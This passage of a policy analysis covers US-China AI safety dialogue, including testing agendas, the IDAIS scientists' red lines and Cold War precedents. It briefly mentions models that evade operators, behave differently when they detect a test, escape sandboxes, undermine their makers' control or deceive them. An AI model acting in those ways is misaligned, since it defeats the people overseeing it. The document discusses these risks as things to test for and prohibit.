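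In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the dangers of its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did, while the two exchanged information.

The exchange would help both sides build safer systems and show each what precautions the other was taking. Without that knowledge, Sheehan writes, leaders will assume that the other side has given up on safety to get ahead, and this fear helps drive a race.

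Each side could learn from the other. Americans have done more technical research on frontier safety, such as tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator. Chinese regulators have years of experience with mandatory registration and testing, which Sheehan says they introduced without dramatically slowing innovation. He admits that some safety methods also make models more capable, and suggests weighing the safety gain against the capability gain. If a method made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it.

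He doesn't expect either side to believe the other's promises. But when an official claims to take a risk "very seriously", specialists can ask detailed questions, and the answers often show whether anyone has thought hard about the risk.

Evidence of this kind could affect the race. A government worried about catastrophe may hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and a few convincing meetings might create that trust without a treaty. The meetings would not change the mind of a government that sees little danger.

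The main weakness of Sheehan's approach is that it relies on each country to follow its own interest, and a race happens when both conclude that their interest requires speed. Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and that the governments would then have to adapt quickly. By then, they might have very little time to negotiate limits.

Each side could also use what it learns about the other's AI programme against it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, who supports talks because they show where China is going with AI. Without them, she said, Americans would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials who read that would have a reason to disclose less in future talks.

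### Starting with tests, or with criminals

Singer would limit the talks to extreme risks and begin with how to test for them. He compares these tests to crash tests for cars, though he notes that AI models keep changing after release, as developers update them and users discover new abilities. The two sides could discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. They should not share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology, or their methods of extracting sensitive data from models. American companies would help officials decide what was safe to discuss. Singer thinks a grand bargain to end most of the rivalry over AI is neither realistic nor desirable.

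A crash test protects people because a regulator can keep a dangerous car off the road. Singer's talks could produce better tests, but the two governments would have no agreed response when a model failed one. Tests before public release would also miss models that a company uses only in-house.

Still, shared testing methods could supply some of the data that Lewis finds missing. At the same event in October, Sheehan suggested that the two sides compare ways of assessing loss of control and of testing models that behave differently when they detect a test, and that they discuss how to build sandboxes that actually contain a model. Governments would need this knowledge before they could set a sensible limit on frontier AI.

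Xiao would begin with misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, which she thinks offers the clearest chance of early cooperation. The two governments could agree on types of critical infrastructure to protect, draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities, and make their labels for AI-generated material compatible. She would add malfunctions of frontier models, which a joint technical group could discuss at regular meetings, and effects on society, such as harm to children and lost jobs. She thinks effects on society may be the least politically sensitive of the three.

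She also criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared dangers while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and Beijing for asking for substantive technical talks without publishing a clear agenda or objectives. The lack of a Chinese agenda, she writes, has let the United States shape many of the proposed items. If Chinese officials do want American laboratories to slow down, as Trump said in September, publishing an agenda would be the easiest way to raise the subject.

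Preventing misuse would not by itself slow the race, and it might make the race harder to see, because the surest way to keep a dangerous model from criminals is not to release it.

### Has the relationship reached its limit?

If Chris McGuire is right that the September results are near the limit of what the relationship allows, no larger agenda would work. VOA reports that he still sees some value in talking, because both governments could learn more about the risks and build a little confidence.

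He may be right about this autumn, but such limits can change quickly, as Washington's did after the alarm over Claude Mythos. He also explains China's position by saying it is close enough to expect to catch up, which leaves it unclear what would happen if the gap widened. Chinese leaders who gave up hope of catching up might be more willing to accept limits, or they might decide that American export controls had left them with nothing to discuss.

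### What Chinese and Western scientists have agreed

Some unofficial talks have gone much further than the official ones. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), leading computer scientists and policy experts from China and the West meet and sign joint statements. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the series in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

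| Meeting | Main request | What it said that bears on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | International coordination on advanced AI | Governments should "rein in reckless competition" |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines for AI | No AI should improve itself without human approval and assistance |
| Venice, September 2024 | Developers should show their own authorities that their systems won't cross the red lines | States will eventually have to go further |
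| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that outsiders can verify | Some AI systems already undermine their makers' efforts at control |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | Loss of control is one of the broader challenges ahead |

The request to restrain competition, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, is the closest of these to a call for talks on the race. The Beijing meeting produced more specific rules. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that AI systems should also not seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about any of this.

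The rule on self-improvement is a fairly weak barrier to superintelligence because it allows an AI system to build a better successor if people approve and help. A laboratory could therefore pursue recursive self-improvement without breaking the rule as long as its managers approved each new model, even hastily.

In the same statement, the signatories asked governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. This would matter more to the race, because a government that knew about every large run in its territory would be much better placed to limit them later. The signatories also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

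In Venice, the scientists proposed that authorities in each country apply the red lines at first, with an international body to coordinate them. This resembles Sheehan's plan, but IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds penalties, such as denying market access to those who ignore global standards.

By 2026 the group's most urgent concern had shifted to cyberattacks. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities. The shift is understandable, since the London meeting took place in the month that Anthropic announced Mythos. It also brought the scientists' agenda close to Bessent's. The scientists were still interested in the larger danger of losing control. In July, the Singapore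 AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which Chinese and Western scientists contributed, listed assessing that risk among its research priorities.

### Why the red lines stayed out of the official talks

The scientists presented the red lines to senior officials in Beijing, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Two months later in Geneva, by the American account, a Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic subject. The enthusiastic officials may not have written the delegation's instructions, and their praise for the scientists' statement did not commit China to act on it.

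The scientists have kept their access to Chinese leaders. In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had just signed the Shanghai statement, met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that AI safety came up. It also describes a speech that week by Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the whole Politburo on AI in April. Zheng warned that once AI managed its own training, it might develop beyond people's ability to predict and control it. He added that faster deployment might give a country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

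The texts go no further partly because Track II talks are meant to leave governments uncommitted. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the institution's talks with Tsinghua, says such meetings let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". A government can use some of the results or ignore them all. This makes it easier for participants to be frank, but no official has to respond to what they sign.

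Xiao, who is on the Chinese side of the same talks, thinks the remaining obstacles are more political than technical. She writes that companies and universities have much of the expertise on frontier AI, governments have the authority to act on it, and too few channels connect them. She also wants researchers to be able to meet without worrying that it will make later travel or academic exchanges harder.

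The contents of the statements are another obstacle. An American official who proposed compulsory registration of training runs would contradict Trump, who opposes new regulation of AI. A Chinese official who proposed strict limits on self-improvement would restrict what DeepSeek's founder has reportedly told investors he needs to reach AGI. Stopping terrorists from making pathogens requires much less of either country's laboratories, which probably helps to explain why misuse reached the official agenda first.

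### Stepping stone or substitute?

Many supporters of narrow talks see them as a first step. MacCarthy and Schonander would have the governments share information and research first. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might follow, but only after the two sides had restored a minimum of trust. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, similarly says that substance will come after trust, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. He expects the talks to reach the sensitive subjects of distillation and the use of AI in weapons later, but does not mention the speed of development. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

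The Brookings–Tsinghua group's experience gives this view some support. Ryan Hass, who has taken part for seven years, says that some meetings seem to achieve nothing and then the talks suddenly become much more productive. So one seemingly unproductive meeting is poor evidence that a dialogue has failed.

But narrow talks could also replace talks on the race. Senior officials have little time together, and a government that has agreed to a hotline can cite it when critics ask what it is doing about superintelligence. Success might also reduce the pressure to do more, because a fast race would look less dangerous than it is if the two countries became good at containing small accidents.

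American and Soviet diplomacy offers evidence for both possibilities. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. In August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Formal talks on limiting strategic arms began in November 1969 and led to the first agreements, SALT I, in May 1972. The narrow agreements thus came nine years before any limits on the arms race. Even then, SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile.

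The test ban, however, partly replaced the ban on all nuclear tests that negotiators had originally wanted. Once the explosions moved underground, the public worried less about fallout, and the two countries went on testing until the early 1990s. Governments did not sign a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

The comparison with AI fails in several places. The Americans and Soviets were limiting weapons that they had already built. Sullivan points out that a new bomb might be somewhat larger or smaller, but officials basically knew what they were dealing with. Forecasts for AI range from a normal technology that spreads over decades to an explosion of superintelligence within a few years. Peaceful and military uses are also much harder to separate for AI than for nuclear power, because the same model can speed up research and help to kill people.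 And if AI is close to automating AI research, there isn't time to repeat the nine years that the Americans and Soviets took to get from a hotline to limits.

The cyber agreement of 2015 is a closer match in that it involved the same two countries. President Barack Obama raised the theft of American intellectual property with Xi at their first summit, in June 2013. On 25 September 2015, after Washington threatened sanctions, the two presidents agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. They also set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline. The security company FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, although the decline had begun in 2014. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

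The 2015 agreement probably did some good for a while, but it did not lead to limits on ordinary spying between governments. It also differed from a slowdown in two ways. The United States said it did not steal secrets for its companies, so it was asking China to stop something without giving up anything itself. And American companies could often detect the break-ins on their own networks, whereas a secret training run in China would leave no trace on an American computer. The agreement is a better guide to the dispute over distillation, where American companies can look for suspicious accounts and Washington is again threatening sanctions.

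The nuclear promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima is the only precedent that concerns AI itself. Sullivan writes that it took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language and an agreement would separate China from Russia. The closest follow-up, two years later, is the unwritten understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen. If his description is correct, a promise about one military use of AI led to a looser promise about others, but not to any discussion of how fast companies build AI.

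These cases suggest that narrow agreements tend to lead to agreements on neighbouring subjects, often only after a scare, so much depends on which narrow subject the governments choose. They could work together on labelling deepfakes for years without getting any closer to a limit on frontier training. If they compared tests for loss of control, they would soon have to discuss what to do when a model failed. An American delegation could begin with Singer's subject and then ask what test result would make each government tell its own laboratories to stop, a question the Center for American Progress would recognise. Neither side would have to slow down to answer it, and McGuire's limit might just allow it.
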